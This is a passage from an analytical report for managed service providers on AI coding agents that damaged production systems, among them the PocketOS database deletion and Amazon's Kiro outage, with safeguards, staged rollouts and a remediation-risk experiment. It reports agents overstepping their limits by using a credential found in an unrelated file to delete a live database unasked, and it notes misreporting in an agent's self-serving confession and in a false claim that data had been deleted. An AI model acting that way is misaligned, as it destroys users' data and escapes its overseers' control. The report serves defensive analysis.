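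## PocketOS and Amazon's Kiro: two agents that changed production systems

Narrow tools on an MCP server limit a model only if it has no other way into the system behind them. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, found an access token in a file and used it to delete the company's live database. Four months earlier, according to the Financial Times, part of Amazon's cloud business went down after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Software developers, not MSPs, were using both agents. The two cases show which safeguards an agent can get past, but not how often an MSP's agent would do similar damage.

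### From a credential mismatch to a deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. During the task, it came across credentials that didn't match.

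According to Crane, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token for that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command to delete a volume and the volume's ID. Railway's software accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database.

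Crane said this took nine seconds. The backups that Railway kept with the volume disappeared too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still being billed but no longer had an account.

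### When it happened and what came back

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane published his post on Saturday the 25th, wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and called 23 April the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the 24th. Where the deletion is dated 25 April, that date is probably the post's. The ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) dates the post correctly but calls Sunday the day after the incident.

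On that Sunday, according to Leib, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows the announcement dated 27 April, perhaps because of a time difference. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch. The rental firms had been without their data for about two days by then. Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

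Railway said PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery appeared complete. PocketOS had meanwhile been running on the three-month-old copy, so someone presumably had to merge the weekend's new bookings with the recovered ones.

The recovery was possible because Railway keeps copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on 28 April (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). He also wrote that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, which suggests that they still existed. Crane had good reason to think they were gone, because Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Whether or not they still existed, he couldn't restore them himself.

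### How much the agent's "confession" proves

Crane and Railway each had an interest in blaming the other. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway's Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. The points they agree on are therefore well supported. Both published the same command, and both said that the token gave access to everything in the account and that the deletion ran immediately, without confirmation.

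The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. When Crane asked it after the deletion why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat such details with caution because some came from the chatbot.

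When a language model is asked to explain an earlier action, it writes new text based on the conversation so far. Here the conversation would have included the command, the company's rules and a question from the man whose database was gone. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely answer to that question, whether or not it describes what led the model to choose the command. One rule the agent said it had broken prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The request to Railway was not a git command, so the rule as worded didn't apply, although the agent had certainly gone against its spirit.

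The explanation affects the choice of remedy. A clear label might have stopped the agent if it mistook the volume for a staging one, but might have made no difference if it never considered which environment the volume belonged to. A full session record of what the agent read and wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence on this point than an answer it gave afterwards.

An agent can also wrongly report that it has done damage. In May 2026, a Railway customer reported that the company's own AI agent had told him it had erased his live database volume and created a new one (danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that his screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", meaning that Railway had never applied them. The agent could only prepare changes for a person to review.

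### Instructions and enforced limits

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor's instructions to the model contained more. These rules probably prevent many mistakes, but nothing stops a command if the model fails to apply them. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that real limits belong in the systems that carry out commands.

Cursor also advertised guardrails that can block destructive commands and a mode that keeps the agent from changing anything until a person approves its plan. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned either on, so they may have failed or been off.

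Railway's software did enforce the token's limits, but they were far too broad. Crane complained that every Railway token in effect allows everything. Abdelwahab replied that customers can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that Railway's setup process made that scope the easiest choice.

Both have a point. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS used its token to manage web addresses, presumably including those of its live service, so it may have needed one that worked in production. The restrictions Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token confined to production could apparently still have deleted the production database. Crane wanted a token that could only change web addresses.

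Railway had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but only for people using its dashboard. There, only an administrator could make a destructive change, and they had to pass a second sign-in check if their account had one set up. Railway then emailed the administrators and gave them 48 hours to cancel (Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*). The agent's request went through the API, the interface for other software, where deletion was immediate. A reply in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum) confirms this difference.

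Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. A delay suits the API better than a confirmation prompt because many programs that use it run unattended, and an AI agent might answer the prompt itself. The delay also makes it less important that whoever issues a command hesitates first. Railway (2026) wrote in its release notes that a human hesitates before a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool".

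Somebody still has to notice the deletion before the 48-hour delay ends. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an agent deletes an accounting firm's archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

The weakness in the backups was known well before the incident. A customer who often wiped test volumes had asked how to protect the backups in case he wiped the live volume by accident, and another user replied that it didn't seem possible (tlonny, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*). In August 2026, Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and it recommended that customers also export copies they control. Those copies need a separate account whose credentials the agent can't read, because an agent that finds one token in a file may find the other. They also have to be recent, unlike PocketOS's copy,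 which was three months old.

### Amazon's Kiro

The account of the Amazon interruption comes mainly from anonymous employees. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, which is another case of the borrowed identity problem. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

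Amazon replied on 20 February 2026, the day after the report appeared, that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

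Amazon disputed the cause and importance of the event more than the sequence. Its reply called the interruption brief but gave no duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. The account of the deletion therefore comes from the newspaper's sources, while Amazon acknowledges the faulty permissions. The newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage involving an AI tool is less certain. Amazon called it entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

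Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and added staff training. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Requiring review for everyone is reasonable even if Amazon is right about the cause, because a second engineer might have questioned a plan to delete the environment, whoever proposed it. In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for AI agents and checks of their actions against rules, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

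### Which barriers were missing

| Barrier | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Failed: the agent had rules against guessing and destructive commands | Not known |
| Scope of the token or role | Failed: the token covered the whole account | Failed: the engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Separation of test and live systems | Failed: staging was separate, but the token worked in both | Not known: no account mentions a test system |
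| Confirmation by a person | Absent from the API | Second approval absent; Kiro's own request for permission either off or granted |
| Delayed deletion | Absent from the API, present in the dashboard | Not known |
| Separate backups | PocketOS's usable copy was three months old; Railway's off-site copy worked | Not known |

PocketOS had some form of nearly every barrier, but the token bypassed several at once. Separating test data from live data would have contained a mistake made with staging credentials, but the agent's token worked in both environments. An MSP that counts its safeguards should also check how many depend on the same credential.

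The "Not known" entries for Kiro are a reason to compare the two cases cautiously. A company that deletes an environment to rebuild it may have all its data safe elsewhere and lose only time. PocketOS lost its records, and only Railway could restore them.

### Were the permissions at fault, or the AI?

Amazon called the December interruption "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The case for this view is strong. Railway's software would have carried out the same request from a person, a script or an attacker. With narrower permissions, neither agent could have done what it reportedly did, whatever it had concluded. An organisation can also test a permission by trying a forbidden command and seeing whether the system blocks it, but a record of good behaviour, however long, can't prove that a model will never choose a harmful command.

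But a mistake in permissions does no damage until someone uses it. PocketOS's token had been lying in a file. An employee with a credential problem in staging would most likely have asked a colleague for the right credential, and few would have searched for another token and used it to delete a storage volume. An agent that keeps looking for a way round an obstacle is more likely to find old mistakes like this. Abdelwahab similarly wrote that the link between what people ask of an agent and what it does is "looser" than with a human.

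Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that is true of each task, an agent can attempt far more tasks. As an invented example, suppose a technician is refused sign-in ten times a week and, once in 10,000 refusals, tries a powerful credential they happen to find. The technician would do this about once in 19 years. An equally careful agent that is refused 200 times a week would do it about once a year, and one that is ten times less careful would do it about ten times a year. An old permission error can therefore become urgent even though nobody has changed the permission.

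This argument fits PocketOS better than Kiro. In the reported version of the Amazon case, Kiro used permissions the engineer already had, rather than searching for a credential, and chose a drastic fix. Amazon is right that the same thing could happen with any tool, but an ordinary script would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that step into it.

So the permissions and the agent's choice both contributed. The permissions are the better place to start because limiting them constrains every model and every person. Waiting for better models to solve the problem would be a mistake. In July 2026, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, had confused a live database with a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

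### What carries over to an MSP

Most of the agents in the earlier sections have less freedom than a coding agent, which can typically read files and write its own commands. The PocketOS case is relevant to agents that can run arbitrary commands, and to technicians who use a coding agent on the PC where they keep their RMM keys. Abdelwahab wrote that the predefined tools on Railway's MCP server make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". This could only be true of an agent with no other way to reach Railway, and the PocketOS agent didn't need the MCP server.

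Clients' machines are a larger problem because an agent that can send the endpoint program any command can read almost every file on the device. At Hill Street Dental, that might include an old script containing an administrator's password. If the agent can't sign in to the print server, it could find that password and use it. The MSP would do well to search for stored passwords, remove them and change them before it lets an agent run commands there. The execution layer could also escalate a refused sign-in to a technician and block further changes in that job until the technician has looked at it. Some harmless jobs would then stop because of a mistyped password, but that is much less serious than a deleted database.

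An MSP also needs to test its safeguards through the interface that the agent uses. A confirmation box or undo button that a vendor demonstrates in the dashboard may not exist in the API. Datto's decision to block outside software from deleting devices is a better approach because it restricts programs more than people. For anything else that an agent could delete, a technician can create a test object, delete it through the API and check whether it can be restored.

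The same test applies to backups. If the account that the agent uses for repairs can also delete backups or shorten the time the system keeps them, one mistaken job could remove both the data and the backups needed to restore it. Automatic rollback wouldn't help much if it relied on those same backups. PocketOS was lucky that its hosting company had another copy. A dental practice with an on-site server has only the backups that it or its MSP has arranged, and the MSP should know how old the newest one is before an agent changes anything on that server.

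Good permissions and backups don't remove the risk of bad advice. In March 2026, Amazon described a separate incident in its retail business in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The AI tool made no changes itself. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was gone before the meeting where staff discussed it. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI. MSPs keep similar notes on every client, and some will describe servers that the client replaced years ago. If an agent bases a proposal on an outdated note, a technician who checks the proposal against the same note won't find the error.

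## The Kaseya attack of 2021 and the CrowdStrike update of 2024: one channel into many organisations

The agent at PocketOS deleted one company's database. An MSP's agent works through software that reaches many companies, so one wrong command could damage all of them. Two earlier incidents, neither involving an AI agent, show how widely damage can spread this way. In July 2021, criminals used VSA, an RMM product made by Kaseya, to encrypt files at as many as 1,500 businesses. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

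### From VSA servers to dentists' offices

MSPs could use VSA as a service hosted by Kaseya or install it on their own servers. The attackers broke into servers that customers ran themselves. According to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*, they exploited unknown flaws to get past the sign-in and run commands. They then used VSA's standard functions to send the devices that each server managed ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Kaseya found no evidence that the attackers had altered VSA's code. They did not need to, because RMM software is designed to run programs on clients' machines.

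The US Justice Department gave a similar account when it charged Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian national. Its *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* alleges that he made the product's own functions deploy the ransomware. A court later sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison for his role in more than 2,500 attacks, according to the department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*.

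Three days after the attack, Kaseya (2021) said that the criminals had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers. Gately (2021) reported in *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* that about 35 of these were MSPs. The ransomware spread through them to between 800 and 1,500 of the roughly one million small businesses that Kaseya's customers managed. If nearly all of those businesses were clients of the 35 MSPs, each breached MSP gave the attackers access to an average of 23 to 43 more companies.

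Kaseya described the typical business as a dentist's office, accounting firm or restaurant with fewer than 30 employees, though Nordot reported that the attack also shut down a major Swedish supermarket chain. Kaseya gave no count of infected systems, but the attackers claimed more than a million, according to Kroll's *Addressing the Ransomware Attack Against Kaseya VSA Customers* (2021). That would average about 670 machines at each of 1,500 businesses, which is hard to believe of companies this small.

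The separate servers probably limited the damage, because the attackers had to break into each one and could reach only one customer's clients through it. Kaseya found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any customer of its hosted service.

### Nine days without the RMM

Kaseya learned of the attack at about 2 p.m. on Friday, 2 July. Within an hour it shut down its hosted service as a precaution, and it told customers to switch off their own servers. Kaseya's *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021) recorded no new reports of compromised customers after Saturday. But the shutdown also took the RMM away from MSPs that the attackers had never reached.

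Kaseya postponed the restart of its hosted service from 5 July to 6 July, then found a problem during the restart that delayed it again. It released a repaired version on 11 July and had all hosted customers back early the next morning. Meanwhile, CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* advised affected clients to return to managing updates by hand. An MSP that leaves most first-line repairs to an AI agent needs staff who can make those repairs without the agent or the RMM, possibly for more than a week.

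The security company Huntress (2021) warned that some servers that had been switched off might still hold jobs that would encrypt more machines once the servers were reconnected. Kaseya gave customers a tool to clear the accumulated jobs before restarting. An emergency stop for an AI agent also needs to clear queued jobs. If the agent has queued a bad script for 30 offline laptops, blocking new commands won't stop the script from running when the laptops reconnect.

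Clients with good backups could restore their files. The others had to wait until 21 July, when Kaseya obtained a decryption key from a third party. Kaseya said the key worked on every fully encrypted file, and denied paying a ransom, directly or through anyone else. CISA told clients to keep backups disconnected from their networks. It also told MSPs to separate clients' data and not to share access between client networks, so that one break-in would give attackers access to fewer companies.

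### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that watches each device for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that the company updates the sensor's code occasionally but sends it new detection settings 10 to 12 times a day (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, hearing transcript, 2025).

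In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a feature to its sensor to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 fields, while the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as the settings accepted any value in the 21st field, because the sensor then never read that field. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and the four sets of settings it sent to customers in March and April all accepted any value there.

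On 19 July, CrowdStrike released settings that required a particular value in the 21st field. Its validation program passed them because the definition it checked them against had 21 fields. On customers' machines, the list of values had no 21st entry, so the sensor read past the end of the list into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the four earlier releases as one reason for sending out the new settings. Those releases had run on customers' machines for months without trouble, but none had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that it worked. An MSP can make the same mistake with a script that restarts whichever service the agent names, if it takes a thousand successful restarts of the print spooler as evidence that the script can safely restart a client's database.

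CrowdStrike already released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent the settings to all customers "in one session", as Meyers put it, because it regarded them as configuration, not code.

The faulty settings were live for 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that they affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call systems failed. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

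### Why people had to repair the machines one at a time

CrowdStrike withdrew the settings after 78 minutes, which protected machines that connected later. But many machines that already had them crashed at every start, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired network, so that it might download the corrected file before crashing. If it crashed again, someone had to repair it by hand or start it from a prepared USB drive. If its disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key.

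An RMM can't repair a machine in this state, because its endpoint program runs only when Windows does. If an MSP had 1,000 crashed machines and each took 15 minutes to fix, the work would take 250 hours, not counting travel. Five technicians would need more than a week. They would also need the recovery keys, so an MSP should keep a copy somewhere that doesn't depend on its clients' Windows servers.

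CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and Meyers said that most of the recovery happened after that. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. That figure includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so it isn't the share of crashed machines that were working again.

### Limits on mistakes and limits on attackers

| | Kaseya's VSA, 2021 | CrowdStrike's Falcon, 2024 |
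|---|---|---|
| Who sent the command | Criminals | CrowdStrike |
| Channel | Servers run by about 50 customers | CrowdStrike's own update service |
| Reach | 800 to 1,500 businesses | 8.5 million machines |
| Time to the emergency response | Within an hour of the first warning | 78 minutes after release |
| Damage | Encrypted files | Windows crashed, often at every start |
| Way back | Backups, or a key after 19 days | A corrected file on each machine |

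CrowdStrike has since begun to release settings in stages too, first to its own machines, then to customers who choose to be early adopters, and then to the rest. After each stage, it collects data on crashes and performance before it continues or rolls the release back. Customers can delay or refuse the settings, and Meyers said that CrowdStrike can't override that choice. Delaying leaves their machines without the newest protection for a while.

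*Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) also lists better validation and testing, outside reviews, and new checks in the sensor itself. The sensor now compares the number of values with the number of fields before it reads them, which would prevent the same crash even if every earlier test missed the error.

Staged rollouts help against mistakes because the owner of the channel wants to stop when something breaks. An attacker who controls the channel will skip the stages if the server allows it. To slow an attacker, an MSP needs limits that the server's administrator account can't remove, such as a second person's approval or separate systems for separate groups of clients. Those limits are less useful against mistakes, because a second approver at CrowdStrike could easily have read the new settings without knowing that the sensor supplied only 20 values.

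An AI agent can cause either kind of incident, by misdiagnosing a fault or by following an instruction that an outsider planted in a ticket. An MSP therefore needs both kinds of limit, and the agent's account must not be able to change them.

### How many trial devices are enough?

As with dry runs on tickets, if a change breaks a fraction f of devices, the probability that a trial on k random devices breaks at least one is 1 - (1 - f)^k. For a change that breaks 2% of devices and a trial on 50, this is 1 - 0.98^50, or about 64%.

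| Share of devices that the change breaks | 10 trial devices | 50 trial devices | 150 trial devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A trial on one ordinary PC would probably have exposed the CrowdStrike fault. The sensor crashed Windows the next time it evaluated the new settings, which would happen on almost any machine with the affected version. Small trials are much worse at finding a fault that affects one device in a thousand.

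Staging can still prevent much of the damage from a less common fault. If an MSP released a change that breaks 2% of devices to its whole fleet of 2,000 at once, it would break 40. A trial on 50 random devices breaks one on average, but there is a 36% chance that it breaks none, in which case the MSP releases the change to the rest and breaks all 40. On average, a release staged this way breaks about 15 devices. Adding a second stage of 300 devices lowers the average to about three, since a fault missed in the first stage will almost certainly appear in the second.

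These figures hold only if the MSP notices every broken device in the trial. If it notices only half of them, the chance that a trial on 50 devices reveals the fault falls from 64% to about 39%. A printing fault won't show on a PC that nobody prints from, and a fault in the payroll program may not show until the end of the month. A trial therefore has to last long enough for people to do their normal work, and somebody has to ask them how it went.

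### When only one client has the fault

The formula also assumes that the MSP picks its trial devices at random from the whole fleet. Many MSPs would probably start with their own office and a couple of patient clients instead. This may work nearly as well for a fault that can occur anywhere, but it will miss one caused by the unusual setup of a client outside the trial.

An MSP might have 40 clients with 50 devices each. One client, Hill Street Dental, runs an old X-ray program on 40 of its PCs, and a change to a Windows setting stops that program from working. This affects 40 of the MSP's 2,000 devices, again 2%. But if all the trial devices are at the MSP's office and two other clients, the chance of finding the fault is zero, whether the trial uses 50 devices or 100.

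Moving Hill Street to the last stage because its software is old wouldn't help either. No device in the earlier stages has the X-ray program, so the change would work elsewhere for weeks and then stop the practice's work in one morning.

The MSP would do better to try the change on one random PC at every client. That takes 40 devices and has an 80% chance of finding the fault, compared with 64% for 50 devices drawn from the whole fleet. Two PCs per client raise the chance to 96%. If the technicians know about the X-ray program, they can choose a PC that runs it and be nearly certain to find the fault. The MSP can then hold the change back from Hill Street's other PCs until someone at the practice has taken an X-ray on the trial machine.

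Servers are harder, because a small client may have only one, with settings that exist nowhere else. Trials on other machines can't show how that server will react, so the MSP has to rely on a recent backup.

### Many small repairs with the same mistake

An MSP can roll out an update in stages because the update is a single change that somebody decides to release. An AI agent's repairs, by contrast, are separate changes. Each responds to a different ticket, usually changes one machine, and may look sensible to anyone who reviews it.

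In a hypothetical case, employees at 30 clients complain over six weeks that their PCs are slow. The agent finds an unfamiliar background service using the disk heavily on 120 of these PCs. It concludes that the service is unnecessary and disables it. The PCs speed up, the employees confirm the fix, and the tickets close. But the service belongs to the backup software, so the 120 PCs no longer have working backups, and nobody finds out until an employee needs to restore a lost file.

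Even a running total for each script, as suggested earlier, might miss the pattern if the agent stops the service on one PC, removes it from the startup list on another and uninstalls it on a third. The usual check after a repair wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it tests only whether the PC is faster.

The agent's average error rate doesn't reveal this danger. If technicians handle the 120 tickets and each decision has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, they will make about six mistakes on average, and rarely more than a dozen. If the agent bases all 120 decisions on one belief that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average is also six, but the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of making 120 mistakes and otherwise makes none. An MSP could run such an agent for months, see no errors, and conclude that it was safer than its staff.

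Technicians aren't fully independent either. They read the same notes and copy each other's fixes, so a wrong note can mislead a whole team. But a team usually includes someone who has seen the backup software before, while copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake at every client. A second AI product may not provide an independent check if it uses the same model.

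Shared mistakes are at least easier to find and correct than independent ones, once somebody looks in the right place. If a technician checks the backups on five of the 120 PCs, all five will show the problem. If errors were independent and affected 5% of PCs, a sample of five would include an affected PC only 23% of the time. A good audit log then lets the MSP find the remaining PCs and turn the service back on, but the MSP can't recreate the backups they missed.

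The MSP could make the execution layer count changes by what they affect, across all clients and whatever command the agent used. When the agent disables the same service for the fifth time, the software would pause further changes to it and ask a technician to find out what the service does. From then on, the MSP can treat the repair as a release, with a trial at each client and a wait between stages. Five is an arbitrary number, and a spooler restart doesn't need the same caution as a change that stays in place. (The experiment in the next section uses a formula for blast radius, but a formula that scores each action separately would also miss a pattern like this one.)

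A change to the agent itself also needs staging. When a vendor switches to a new model or rewrites the agent's instructions, the agent may start making different decisions at every client on the same day. The vendor may treat new instructions as configuration, as CrowdStrike did with its settings. Before accepting such a change, an MSP could dry-run the changed agent on a few hundred old tickets and compare its proposed repairs with the earlier ones. If the vendor allows it, the MSP could then switch over a few clients at a time. If the vendor updates all its customers at once, the MSP can still require approval for the agent's repairs during the first few days.

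## An experiment on deciding whether to act at all

Staged trials limit the damage from a bad repair once somebody has decided to make it. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision*, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that deciding whether to act is the harder problem. Most automated repair systems generate a fix and rely on manual approval for safety, although a wrong repair often does more harm than no repair. Their system also judges whether a proposed fix is safe to execute. They tested it on a simulated booking service with one owner, which is very different from the office PCs of 40 small companies, but their way of scoring risk could work for an MSP too.

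### Four possible responses to a fault

The system can execute a repair from a fixed list of 12, escalate to a person, wait, or do nothing. Waiting makes sense when a fault may clear by itself, as when a print queue looks stuck because it holds one very long document. Doing nothing is right when the fault is already gone, as with the full disk that another script cleared before Atera's Robin got to it.

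Dai and colleagues treat the choice as a constrained Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model of decisions made in sequence, in which each action changes the situation and earns a reward, and a separate cost has to stay under a limit. In simplified form, the system looks for the policy π, a rule that picks a response for every situation, that solves this problem:

maximise S(π), subject to F(π) ≤ ε

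S is the expected repair success, and F is the expected false remediation rate, or how often the system executes a fix that fails or makes matters worse. The goal is to repair as much as possible while keeping F at or below the safety budget ε, which Dai and colleagues set at 10%.

A separate limit on bad repairs rules out any policy that exceeds it, however much the policy fixes. If a designer instead subtracted a penalty for bad repairs from the score for good ones, enough extra successes would offset any number of bad repairs.

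The budget limits only the average rate of bad repairs, though, and counts them all equally, regardless of the harm they do. A policy could stay within 10% by handling 90 print spoolers perfectly and ruining ten databases. The system therefore also needs to judge how much harm each action could do.

### Three risks for each action

Dai and colleagues score every candidate action on three risks, each from 0 to 1. Blast radius estimates how far the effects would spread through the services that depend on the target. Irreversibility is 1 minus the action's reversibility. Uncertainty reflects how little information the system has about this action in this situation, and it rises sharply when no past incident resembles the current one.

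In their example, restarting a database and clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies) both have a 70% chance of fixing the fault. The restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25. Clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. The limits in the last column are invented for illustration.

| | Restart the database | Clear the cache | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
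| Expected success | 70% | 70% | None |
| Blast radius | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Irreversibility | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Software that ranks fixes by expected success would rank these two equally. With the limits, it rejects the restart for exceeding both and can go ahead with the cache fix.

Averaging the two risks would also separate these actions (0.725 against 0.06), but an average can hide one extreme value. Suppose deleting a stuck print queue has a blast radius of 0.10 and an irreversibility of 0.90, while another repair scores 0.50 on both. Both actions average 0.50, so a limit of 0.52 on the average would allow both, but the separate limits would block the deletion.

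The same problem arises when a repair takes several steps. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool use by AI agents, gives a sequence the reversibility score of its least reversible step. If an agent copies a file, changes a setting and deletes the only backup, the sequence scores zero, and the software reports the deletion as the bottleneck.

Blast radius is hard to estimate. In production records from the Chinese company Alibaba, Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, found that restarting one service affected a median of eight services, with a 99th percentile of 59 and a maximum of 177. The connections between services also change while the system runs, as developers switch features on and divert traffic. Dai and colleagues trained their estimate on a fixed map of services and acknowledge that it may need regular updating where the map changes within minutes.

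### From diagnosis to decision

In one test case, a network fault had cut off part of a payment service. The system had 0.72 confidence in the diagnosis, and the service was highly important to the business.

The system first rated the possible repairs, partly by comparing the fault with similar past incidents. Restarting the service scored highest, at 0.80, and both the fixed runbook and one of the competing learning methods chose it. A restart could have corrupted payments in progress and caused problems in six other services.

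The system then checked each repair against its risk limits. The restart scored 0.52 for blast radius, 0.59 for irreversibility and 0.38 for uncertainty. The irreversibility limit in that situation was 0.55, so the system rejected the restart. Draining connections, which lets existing work finish before traffic stops, scored 0.21, 0.12 and 0.31 on the same measures and passed.

Finally, a gate compared the value of executing this repair with the value of escalating it. The gate accounts for how busy the on-call staff are and how important the affected service is. Here executing had the higher value, and the system resolved the fault in 52 seconds without calling anyone.

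The restart exceeded its limit by only 0.04. A slightly lower estimate of irreversibility would have let it pass that check, and such scores may not be precise enough to make so small a difference meaningful.

### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues used Train Ticket, a railway booking system that researchers built for experiments. Their version had 41 services, small programs that call one another to complete a booking. The team used a tool to inject 11 types of fault modelled on *RCAEval* (2024), a collection of 735 failure cases from three test systems. Their data contained 8,320 decision records.

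A language model that chose repairs without a safety gate succeeded in 72.4% of cases and had a false remediation rate of 21.4%. A fixed runbook, which prescribes a repair for each known fault, did better on both measures, with 76.1% and 18.3%. The full system succeeded in 78.6% of cases, had a false remediation rate of 11.2%, and escalated 36.5% of its decisions.

The gain in success over the runbook is only 2.5 percentage points. The main improvement is the 39% fall in the false remediation rate. The ungated model's weak result also suggests that an MSP shouldn't replace a working script with a language model just because the model can handle more kinds of fault.

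Dai and colleagues then removed parts of their system one at a time. Removing the risk limits raised the false remediation rate by 79%, to about 20%, which is worse than the runbook's rate. Merging the three risks into one score raised it by 36%, to about 15.2%. This result supports separate limits better than the database example does, since an average would have handled that example correctly. Removing the comparison with similar past incidents raised the rate to 15.8%, and removing the part of the training that discounts actions the records barely cover raised it to 14.1%.

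Any system can lower its false remediation rate by escalating more decisions. Dai and colleagues therefore adjusted the full system and four alternatives so that each escalated about 34% of decisions.

| Method | Escalated | Success | False remediation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious learning from past records | 34.0% | 76.2% | 14.8% |
| Basic version of the constrained objective | 33.8% | 76.6% | 14.5% |
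| Fixed threshold for escalation | 34.6% | 76.8% | 14.1% |
| Another method of learning under a limit | 34.3% | 77.1% | 13.8% |
| Full system | 34.5% | 78.4% | 11.4% |

The full system still did best, and it restored service about 7% faster than the next fastest method. But its false remediation rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than the strongest alternative's, compared with 7.1 points lower than the runbook's. The runbook was not part of this comparison, so some of the 7.1-point difference may come from handing more cases to people.

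### Success that includes other people's work

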